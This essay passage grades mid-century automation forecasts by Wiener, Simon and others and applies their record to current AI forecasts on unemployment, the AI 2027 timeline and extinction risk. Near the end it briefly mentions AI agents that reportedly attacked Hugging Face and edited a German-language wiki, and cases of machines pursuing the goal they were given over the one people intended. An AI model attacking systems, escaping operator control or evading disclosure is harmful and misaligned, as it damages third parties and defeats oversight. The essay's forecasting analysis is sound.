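In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 100 technical forecasts correct. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were in any of the other eight fields. The panel gave some of its best ratings to the business use of computers and to lasers, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

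Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised by the low total and graded the same list himself. He found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. A grader who accepted near misses could report 74%.

Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected to do much better. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%.

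Kahn and Anthony Wiener got 80% of their computing forecasts right, while the cybernetics writers got only one of their eight technology dates right. The time allowed explains little of this gap. Albright's test allowed 33 years and Simon and Newell allowed themselves ten, but giving all eight dated claims 33 years would add only one hit, Norbert Wiener's control tools. The bigger difference is that Kahn and Anthony Wiener's best computing forecasts were about cheaper communication and wider use of computers, both already under way in 1967, while Simon, Newell and Michael were forecasting machines that could think.

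The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* describes a 2004 study by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho, who found that published forecasts for the computer market were too pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic in the 1950s and realistic from 1958. All eight on-time forecasts in the scorecard also date from 1958 or later. But Simon's worst-timed forecasts date from 1960, so realism about computer sales did not extend to thinking machines.

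Luu grades more strictly than Albright, taking each prediction as written and counting near misses as misses. In Luu's example, the programmer Steve Yegge scores 4.5 on nine predictions from 2004, but would score between 7 and 8 with credit for getting the direction right. The cybernetics writers' score drops similarly if a claim has to be right on every mark it received. They then score 22 of 55, or 40%, overall and 7 of 28 on claims with dates.

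That is still better than Kurzweil's 7% and than most of the other futurists Luu graded, including those closest to the period. Luu found no accurate predictions in an interview with the architect Buckminster Fuller or among those already due in Jacque Fresco's 1969 book. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was mostly too vague to score. Its clearer forecasts included ocean colonies well before 2000 and the end of top-down command in organisations by 2020. The software that now supervises warehouse workers is evidence against the second forecast.

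Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, but Wise found that specific expertise made no difference. The scorecard gives both some support. Simon knew more about computers and economics than most of the others and was right about every direction, but his knowledge did not help him with dates.

In 1981 Arthur Samuel reviewed forecasts for 1984 that he had published some years after 1956. He had correctly predicted that computers would become far smaller, faster and cheaper, and that they would take over business paperwork. But he had wrongly expected every computer to learn from experience, telephones to translate conversations, paper libraries to survive only as museums, and machines to beat the world champions at draughts, chess and Go.

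Samuel also forecast that factory jobs would fall steeply, that the working week would shrink to four days, and that unemployment would still be a problem. He added that making "this dire prediction will, of course, help to nullify it", but in 1981 he wrote that it obviously had not done so. Yet America had more factory workers in 1984 than when he made the forecast, and high unemployment in the early 1980s had other causes. Like Norbert Wiener in 1964, he took unemployment as confirmation without checking whether machines were responsible.

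He thought he had allowed too much for exponential progress, and that the same list might have done better for the year 2000. It would have done a little better, since computers had beaten the best draughts and chess players by then, but the top Go player did not lose to one until 2017. His more useful explanation was that his forecasts also depended on terminals, data transmission and programming languages, which had improved more slowly than the computers themselves. A similar lag delayed Wiener's automatic factory, which needed artificial hands and eyes as well as a computer.

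### Was the reasoning wrong, or only early?

The failed forecasts of mass unemployment and takeover have four common explanations: the reasoning was wrong, the reasoning was right but the forecast was early, policy and protest prevented the outcome, or the forecast depended on a condition that was never met. Each implies something different about what should have happened.

Unemployment stayed ordinary even where automation went furthest, as it should have if Wiener's reasoning about jobs was wrong. New service jobs offset the factory losses in robot-heavy Germany, and in America a larger share of adults had jobs in 2000 than in 1980, when the new control tools were already standard. The tools arrived without causing a depression, so Wiener's mistake was to infer one from the other. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* compares this mistake to a habit described by the economist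 Robin Hanson, of projecting a trend to an extreme "while assuming other things don't change much".

If Wiener was right but early, the crisis should have followed once machines could do what he expected. Language Log's *AI panics* takes roughly the view that he was right but early, arguing that he seriously underestimated how hard pattern recognition and robot control would be. One reader replied that he had not been far off, since General Motors installed a robot in 1961 and Fiat was advertising a car "built by robots" by the end of the 1970s.

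Treating the forecasts as early rather than wrong makes Wiener's unemployment forecast look worse. The tools took about one and a half times as long as he allowed. Stretching the deadline in his letter to Reuther by the same amount puts the crisis no later than 1979, when American unemployment was 5.8%. Doubling it gives 1989, when the rate was 5.3%. Being early does explain Simon's and Michael's misses on thinking machines, most of which came true but took three to seven times as long as forecast. Wiener's 1948 claim that the average person would have nothing to sell is untested, and may also turn out to have been early. Anyone who defends a forecast as early should also give a new date for it.

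### Did anyone prevent it?

If policy or protest had prevented mass unemployment, someone must have acted in time, and places where no one acted should have done worse. Wiener approached the unions, but this never led to the coordinated planning he wanted. Governments did support spending, but if that had been keeping a growing number of people replaced by machines out of unemployment, it should have taken more effort every year, as the Ad Hoc Committee expected. In 2000, however, unemployment was only 4% while the federal government ran a budget surplus.

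Prevention better explains the misses on political control. Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that freedom of thought depends almost entirely on norms and institutions rather than technology. He points out that Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for his pacifism in the First World War, when the most advanced communications technology was the wireless, and that the most technologically advanced countries now tend to be the most democratic.

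If Pinker is right, the same machines should have very different effects under different governments, and they do. Police in London and Xinjiang both use computers to pick people out, but this led to mass internment only in Xinjiang. Still, "hardly at all" is too strong, because protests fell where Chinese police had bought facial recognition, which suggests that the technology itself had some effect. Most of the institutions that protected people in democracies were older than the warnings. The clearest success for protest is the defeat of the National Data Center, and even that only delayed the matching of federal files.

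The nuclear forecast failed because people kept the decision for themselves. Pinker expected people to be this cautious in general, and thought it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing it. Wiener's warning probably had little to do with that caution.

### Did the condition ever hold?

The last explanation works only if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand. Wiener told Reuther that the crisis would come "under any condition", so the explanation doesn't apply to his main unemployment claim. A 1950 newspaper story reprinted by Afflictor does make the depression conditional on the nation misusing the new machines. The misuse Wiener feared was automation for quick profit. If "misuse" instead meant anything that leads to a depression, no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. American manufacturers mostly decided for themselves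 when to automate, with no national plan for the workers, so the condition arguably held, but the depression did not come.

The conditions do matter for the forecasts of takeover. Dubarle's claim that the state would win every game remains untested because the machine he described has not been built. Wiener feared that machines would dominate people if they operated "at a higher and higher psychological level". They now do, but people can still switch them off, and it is too early to tell whether he was wrong.

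The forecasts therefore failed for different reasons. The reasoning behind the unemployment forecasts of 1949 and 1950 was wrong. Institutions and the limits of the machines both help to explain why computers did not produce the kind of state Dubarle feared. People declined to give learning machines control of nuclear weapons.

### Why people remember Wiener

Wiener's reputation has followed the news about AI more closely than it has followed the accuracy of his forecasts. In June 2005, MIT Technology Review's *Cybernought* called him largely forgotten and "past all likelihood of rescue by fashion". In 2013, *The New York Times* published an article of his that it had left unprinted in 1949. By 2016, Language Log had described his 1950 book as the earliest explicit and credible warning about AI that its writer knew of. *Possible Minds*, a 2019 collection of essays on AI, took the same book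 as its starting point, and in that collection Lloyd (2019) called the book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* presents Wiener as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are both prominent today for warning about AI.

After 2005, machines began to recognise faces, win at Go and write prose, so readers went back to the passages that seemed to describe them. His forecasts and the unemployment figures for the 1950s and 1960s had not changed. If AI had stalled instead, readers might now see the same book as a curiosity about robot factories.

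This kind of selection can make mid-century forecasters in general look wiser than they were. Grading Wiener's dull claims as well as his famous ones removes some of the bias within his work. His private letter to Reuther is a small check on the rest, because nobody chose to publish it for its foresight. Two of the letter's three claims with a direction mark are right, compared with ten of fourteen in his published work. Three claims are too few to settle much, but they give no sign that the published forecasts are unusually good.

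The choice of forecasters is harder to correct for. Most of the dull forecasters who were wrong have been forgotten, and so have many who were right. Hardly anyone quotes the Remington Rand vice-president, although he was much closer than Wiener on total jobs. People may also remember a spectacular mistake. They still repeat a remark attributed to Thomas Watson Sr of IBM in 1943, that there was a world market for about five computers, although Schnaars and Carvalho found that it is a misleading guide to what experts expected.

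## How much weight should today's AI risk forecasts get?

The cybernetics writers were right about direction roughly two-thirds of the time, but that figure doesn't directly apply to today's forecasts. A warning that AI will put millions of people out of work by 2030 combines several claims, and the mid-century record gives more reason to trust some than others.

### Taking a forecast apart

A forecast of risk from AI usually has four parts: how the cause leads to the effect, how large the change will be, when it will come, and how companies, governments and ordinary people will respond as it arrives. Forecasters often leave the response unstated, as Wiener did when he assumed that displaced workers would go on competing with the machine.

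Each part needs its own reference class, which is the set of past cases to compare it with. The base rate is how often the thing happened within that set. The scorecard supplies a rough base rate for every part:

| Part | Question | Mid-century base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Does the cause lead to the effect? | 8 of 11 |
| Size | Is the change as large as stated? | 1 of 9 changes that happened |
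| Date | Does it come on time? | 8 of 18 changes that happened, but 1 of 8 in technology |
| Social response | Do people react as the forecaster expects? | 19 of 35 |

The figure for social response is a proxy. It covers predicted effects on jobs, management and power, which depended on how people reacted, but nobody has counted the reactions themselves.

The next step is to move the forecaster's estimate towards the base rate, and further if the forecaster offers little evidence beyond confidence. The step after that is to check how the present case differs from past ones. A difference should change only the part of the forecast it is relevant to. If AI speeds up its own development, that is a reason to expect an earlier date, but it doesn't help predict whether Congress would extend unemployment benefits.

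A forecast is right as a whole only if every part is right. Only a quarter of the dated mid-century claims were marked right every time they were assessed.

### Mass unemployment by 2030

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, gave the same range in November 2026. The deadline is counted from the earliest version, as it was for Wiener's reprints, so it falls in May 2030. Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the American job market. The one that Jassem (2026) highlights in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* has a smaller loss, one in five white-collar jobs, but its four-year period also ends in 2030.

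A version of the claim that can be graded is that American unemployment will average at least 10% in some year up to 2030, mainly because of AI. Laplace's rule is a simple way to estimate the chance of such an event from past trials. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The added constants keep the estimate above zero even when every past trial has failed.

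There have been about seven earlier waves of alarm about automation. They followed the textile machines of the 1810s, an essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1930, Wiener's warnings of 1949 and 1950, the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964, the spread of microchips around 1980, Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* in 1995, and a 2013 estimate from Oxford that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers. None ended in mass unemployment caused by machines. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 1/9, or 11%, chance that the current wave will.

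That count involves a judgement about Keynes. RealClearPolicy's *Does Artificial Intelligence Really Reduce Jobs?* (2022) uses his essay as an example of how badly people predict the future, but American unemployment reached almost 25% three years after he wrote it. A collapse in spending caused that unemployment, so the essay counts as a miss here. Judging by the unemployment rate alone would make it a success and bring the count to 2/9, or 22%.

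Other ways of counting give a lower estimate. R Street's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t* cites a collection of headlines, spanning 100 years, about robots soon taking all the jobs. Counting each year as one failed forecast would give about 1%. However, newspapers copy one another, so the headlines contain far fewer than 100 independent forecasts.

Another reference class uses years instead of alarms. Annual unemployment has stayed below 10% in all 79 years from 1948 to 2026. After n failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one success in the next m trials at m/(n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one year at 10% or higher in the four years to 2030 is 4/84, or 4.8%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, warn that naive use of the rule on past events causes problems. They propose a version that does not depend on how finely time is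 divided, which gives almost the same answer here. *Probability of massive unemployment in the United States*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead fits power laws to the highest annual rates since 1948, which allows estimates for levels not seen in that period, such as 25% or 50%.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them a 50% chance before the first trial. Someone who would have given the first alarm only a 10% chance can add one to the successes and ten to the trials. With no successes in seven alarms, the next alarm then gets a chance of 1/17, or 5.9%.

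None of the figures so far is based on evidence about AI. Some of that evidence is reassuring. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese account of the same essay, gives his reasons. Unemployment had not risen faster in the occupations whose tasks people most often automate with Anthropic's model Claude, and there was no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude systematically did every task. McCrory limited his judgement to only 12 months.

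Readers can combine such evidence with a base rate by converting the base rate to odds and multiplying by how much likelier the evidence would be if the forecast were true than if it were false. For example, if AI's rapid progress on office tasks is three times as likely in a world heading for mass unemployment by 2030 as in one that is not, and a labour market as calm as the present one is half as likely, the two together multiply the odds by 1.5. A base rate of 11%, or odds of 1 to 8, would then rise to 1.5 to 8, or about 16%.

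| Reference class | Successes and trials | Before AI evidence | After AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves of alarm | 0 of 7 | 11% | 16% |
| Waves of alarm, counting the 1930s as a success | 1 of 7 | 22% | 30% |
| Waves of alarm, with a 10% chance for the first | 0 of 7 | 6% | 9% |
| Years since 1948 | 0 of 79 | 5% | 7% |

The multipliers are judgements. Someone who thought AI's progress was ten times as likely in a world heading for mass unemployment as in one that wasn't would get 38% instead of 11%.

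A rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about ten million more people out of work. At the Goldman Sachs estimate of 11,000 jobs a month, AI would eliminate only about half a million jobs by the end of 2030. If the losses instead grew 4.8-fold every year, as the revenue of three leading AI companies did in 2025, they would pass ten million during 2029, though some of those people would find other work. The forecast therefore depends on a steep acceleration that has not yet appeared in the employment figures, and a chance of between 5% and 20% seems reasonable.

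### AI 2027 and the old delays

Forecasts about AI itself need a different correction, because the mid-century technology forecasts mostly came true, but late. The best-known AI forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of the year, meaning far better than the best people at every mental task. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI then kills almost everyone.

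The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked at OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 forecast of the following years as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. That record is encouraging, though the blog's author also helped write *AI 2027*.

The scenario allowed about 33 months for superintelligence. Multiplying this by the delay ratios, the actual waits for the mid-century machines divided by the waits their forecasters had allowed, gives a wide range of dates:

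| Mid-century forecast | Delay ratio | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Master chess | 0.9 | September 2027 |
| Factory control tools | 1.5 | May 2029 |
| Middle-level thinking | 3.1 | October 2033 |
| World chess champion | 4.0 | April 2036 |
| Brain's problem-solving | 6.5 | February 2043 |

The median of the eight ratios is about 4, which points to 2036. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline behind the scenario, expected a similar delay. It had predicted that AI would take about three times as long to become a superhuman programmer as the other forecasters thought.

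But a delay measured on Simon's chess forecast is a crude guide to *AI 2027*, which has itself been open to checking for more than a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, describe a better method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It involves writing a detailed scenario, waiting, measuring how fast events are moving compared with it, and then stretching or shrinking the rest to match. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Dividing 33 months by 0.65 gives 51 months, or mid-2029, which is a delay ratio of about 1.5, the same as for Wiener's control tools.

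The individual results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score was forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. For the length of programming task that AI can complete, the result depended on which forecast was graded. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is fairer because readers had only the published curve to rely on.

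The 65% grade is less exact than it looks, because it also depends on how the predictions were averaged and on estimates of the starting point. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75%, but almost half the predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone replying for the graders said the very low score for AI's help with research came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

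Later measurements brought the dates forward again. A July update to the February post put the pace at about 75%. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%, which implies superintelligence between spring 2028 and spring 2029. They still disagreed widely about when AI would fully automate programming, with median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would happen after October 2070.

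METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, then examined research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2 to the power of 0.8). This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

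This is a large revision to base mainly on one report. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the estimate were 1.4, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

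### Most recent forecasts have been too slow

If the mid-century pattern still held, recent forecasts of AI progress should mostly have been too early. The reverse has been more common. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on world events, about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the chances they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

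| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to remove between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but machines removed only 0.01 million. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

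AI researchers' forecasts were even less accurate for mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be a delay ratio of about 0.06. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July.

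Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main exception. Events they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months, a delay ratio of 1 to 3. Amodei belongs to this group, so the survey researchers' caution is no reason to move his dates earlier.

Shorter-term forecasts from enthusiasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected AI to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. Their one-year forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory, predicting $16 billion in revenue for three AI companies whose revenue reached a rate of $30.4 billion a year. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about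 0.6% did.

The choice of forecasts affects measured accuracy here as much as it did for Kurzweil. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deliberately follows the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September was right.

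For *AI 2027*, the measured pace of recent progress deserves more weight than Simon's delays, but it may not last until superintelligence. If it does, superintelligence arrives by about mid-2029. If the old pattern returns, the chance of superintelligence by then is about 25%, because two of the eight mid-century technology forecasts came true within 1.5 times the time they allowed. A 20% chance that the recent pace lasts therefore gives a 40% chance of superintelligence by mid-2029 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), and a 50% chance gives about 63%. Both figures are probably too high, because master chess and factory control tools were much narrower targets than superintelligence.

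### When a late forecast is also a wrong one

A forecast can miss its date and still be right about the mechanism. Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion, and one did, 30 years later than he expected. If the cause a forecast depends on has not yet arrived, the forecaster has so far been wrong only about the date. The mechanism is in doubt when the cause has arrived but the effect has not followed, as happened with Wiener's forecast when factories installed control computers without causing a depression.

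Two of the ledger's misses show the difference between getting the mechanism wrong and getting the timing wrong. Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists because he thought they would be obsolete once software could read scans. Hospitals now use plenty of such software and still need radiologists, so the mechanism he assumed looks doubtful. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 was mostly wrong about timing, since AI's share missed that mark but was still rising at the deadline.

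The same test applies to loss of operator control. There are already clear cases of the mechanism Wiener described, in which a machine pursues the goal it was given instead of the one people had in mind. If a predicted date for superintelligence passed without it arriving, those cases would still be evidence for the mechanism, but the missed date would weaken the case for expecting it to cause a disaster within the next few years.

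### Does AI belong with the earlier machines?

All the calculations so far depend on AI being similar enough to earlier machines for their record to apply. That record supports people who want to discount the present alarm. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* reports that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million to 12 million between 1760 and 1860, and that unemployment generally stayed modest. Britain's population nearly tripled over the same century, so employment kept up with population despite the new machines. But wages barely rose between 1790 and 1840 while factory owners made large profits, so workers had cause for complaint even without mass unemployment.

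R Street adds that journalists and academics gain attention from predicting doom and lose little when they are wrong. These incentives explain why there have been so many false alarms, but they cannot show that a particular alarm is false. Companies selling AI also have reasons to exaggerate what it can do.

People on the other side argue, in effect, that AI now meets Wiener's 1948 condition for leaving the average person with nothing to sell. If AI can also learn the jobs that displaced people would move into, the old record concerns a different kind of machine. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online essay, rejects the comparison with earlier technology and calls for urgent preparation.

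There are no past trials of machines that can do nearly all paid work, so Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that they would cause mass unemployment. That figure only reflects our ignorance. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Multiplying the two gives an 18–33% chance of mass unemployment, well above most of the estimates from past alarms. But this calculation leaves out the time employers need to adopt the machines, and it treats white-collar work as if it were all paid work. McCrory found no occupation in which Claude could do every task, which is good evidence that AI had not met Wiener's condition by the summer of 2026.

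In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the old reference class. They group AI with electricity and the internet, as a tool whose effects spread through society gradually. They do not mean that its effects will be small, since both of those technologies changed the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why they find it hard to find a middle ground between this view and that of *AI 2027*.

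More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. If AI designs drugs faster, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials, so how soon they benefit depends on how quickly regulators and hospitals can find better ways to test drugs.

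This fits the mid-century record well. Wiener's control tools took 30 years to become standard, even though most of the parts existed when he wrote, and Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment by now. AI companies' rapid revenue growth is evidence on the other side, since customers pay for AI only once they have started using it.

The argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration METR measured keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended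 research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, so the two results are compatible.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against loss of operator control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so the attack did not require anyone outside OpenAI to adopt them. The mid-century forecasts are therefore a much better reference class for forecasts about jobs than for forecasts about machines that escape control.

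### Catastrophes that leave no record

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one episode a year since 2023 in which fears about AI safety dominated public debate. One cause of the September 2026 episode was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". That deadline is still years away, so his warning cannot yet be counted as a failed prediction.

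Even after a forecast of human extinction passes its deadline, we would learn less from its failure than from a failed forecast of mass unemployment. If machines had caused mass unemployment in 1965, people would have been around to record it, so the absence of a record is good evidence that it did not happen. But anyone who checks an extinction forecast after its deadline will find that it failed, because nobody would be left to check it if it had come true.

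*A toy model for technological existential risk*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for a technology that destroys humanity. After 100 draws without a black ball, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one is black at 1/102. The problem with this estimate is that anyone who can calculate it must live in a world where no black ball has been drawn.

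Suppose there are 1,000 safe worlds, each with a 1% risk of extinction per century, and 1,000 dangerous worlds, each with a 50% risk. After five centuries, about 951 of the safe worlds and 31 of the dangerous ones still have people. Historians in all 982 find no past extinction in their archives. Some philosophers think the historians' survival is evidence that they live in a safe world, because many more safe worlds survive. Others think it is no evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else.

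This problem makes our survival so far somewhat less reassuring, but it does not make extinction likely. Better evidence comes from failures that leave witnesses, such as the false nuclear alarm of 1983 or those involving the agents of 2026, and from studying the machines themselves.

Forecasters can still compare AI risk with other events. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected candidate reference classes for a disaster caused by AI more capable than people, but acknowledged that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about extinction by 2100, so readers cannot use that accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to believe.

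### Acting too early and acting too late

Acting on a forecast can be worthwhile even when the predicted event is unlikely. If a measure costs $10 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm in the event of mass unemployment, it is worth taking once the chance of mass unemployment exceeds 10/200, or 5%. Most of the estimates for 2030 are above that. If the measure cost $100 billion, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and all of the estimates are far below that.

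Acting too early to protect jobs does harm. If Reuther had taken up Wiener's offer in 1949 and suppressed automatic machinery, American workers would have lost decades of rising output to avoid a depression that never came. Kapoor and colleagues see a current example in resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing change can give people valuable time to adapt, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

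Responding late to job losses also does harm, but the harm is usually easier to reverse. Unemployment takes months to build up, and a government can prepare larger benefits or retraining in advance and start them only when they are needed. McCrory named two signs to watch for, which would serve as triggers: unemployment starting to rise faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others, and human expertise starting to lose its value when people work with AI agents.

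Loss of control may leave no time for such a trigger. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors argue that AI companies are not on course to make an automated researcher that reliably shares human goals, and that using a flawed one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. An unnecessary pause would delay useful medicines and other benefits, perhaps by years, but if they are right and nobody acts, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

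That asymmetry does not justify every precaution, since an indefinite halt would not be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were small enough. It does favour starting with measures that are easy to reverse and useful however soon superintelligence arrives, such as outside testing, better monitoring of AI agents and prompt reports when they misbehave. For example, faster disclosure of the edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German-language wiki would have been useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2043.
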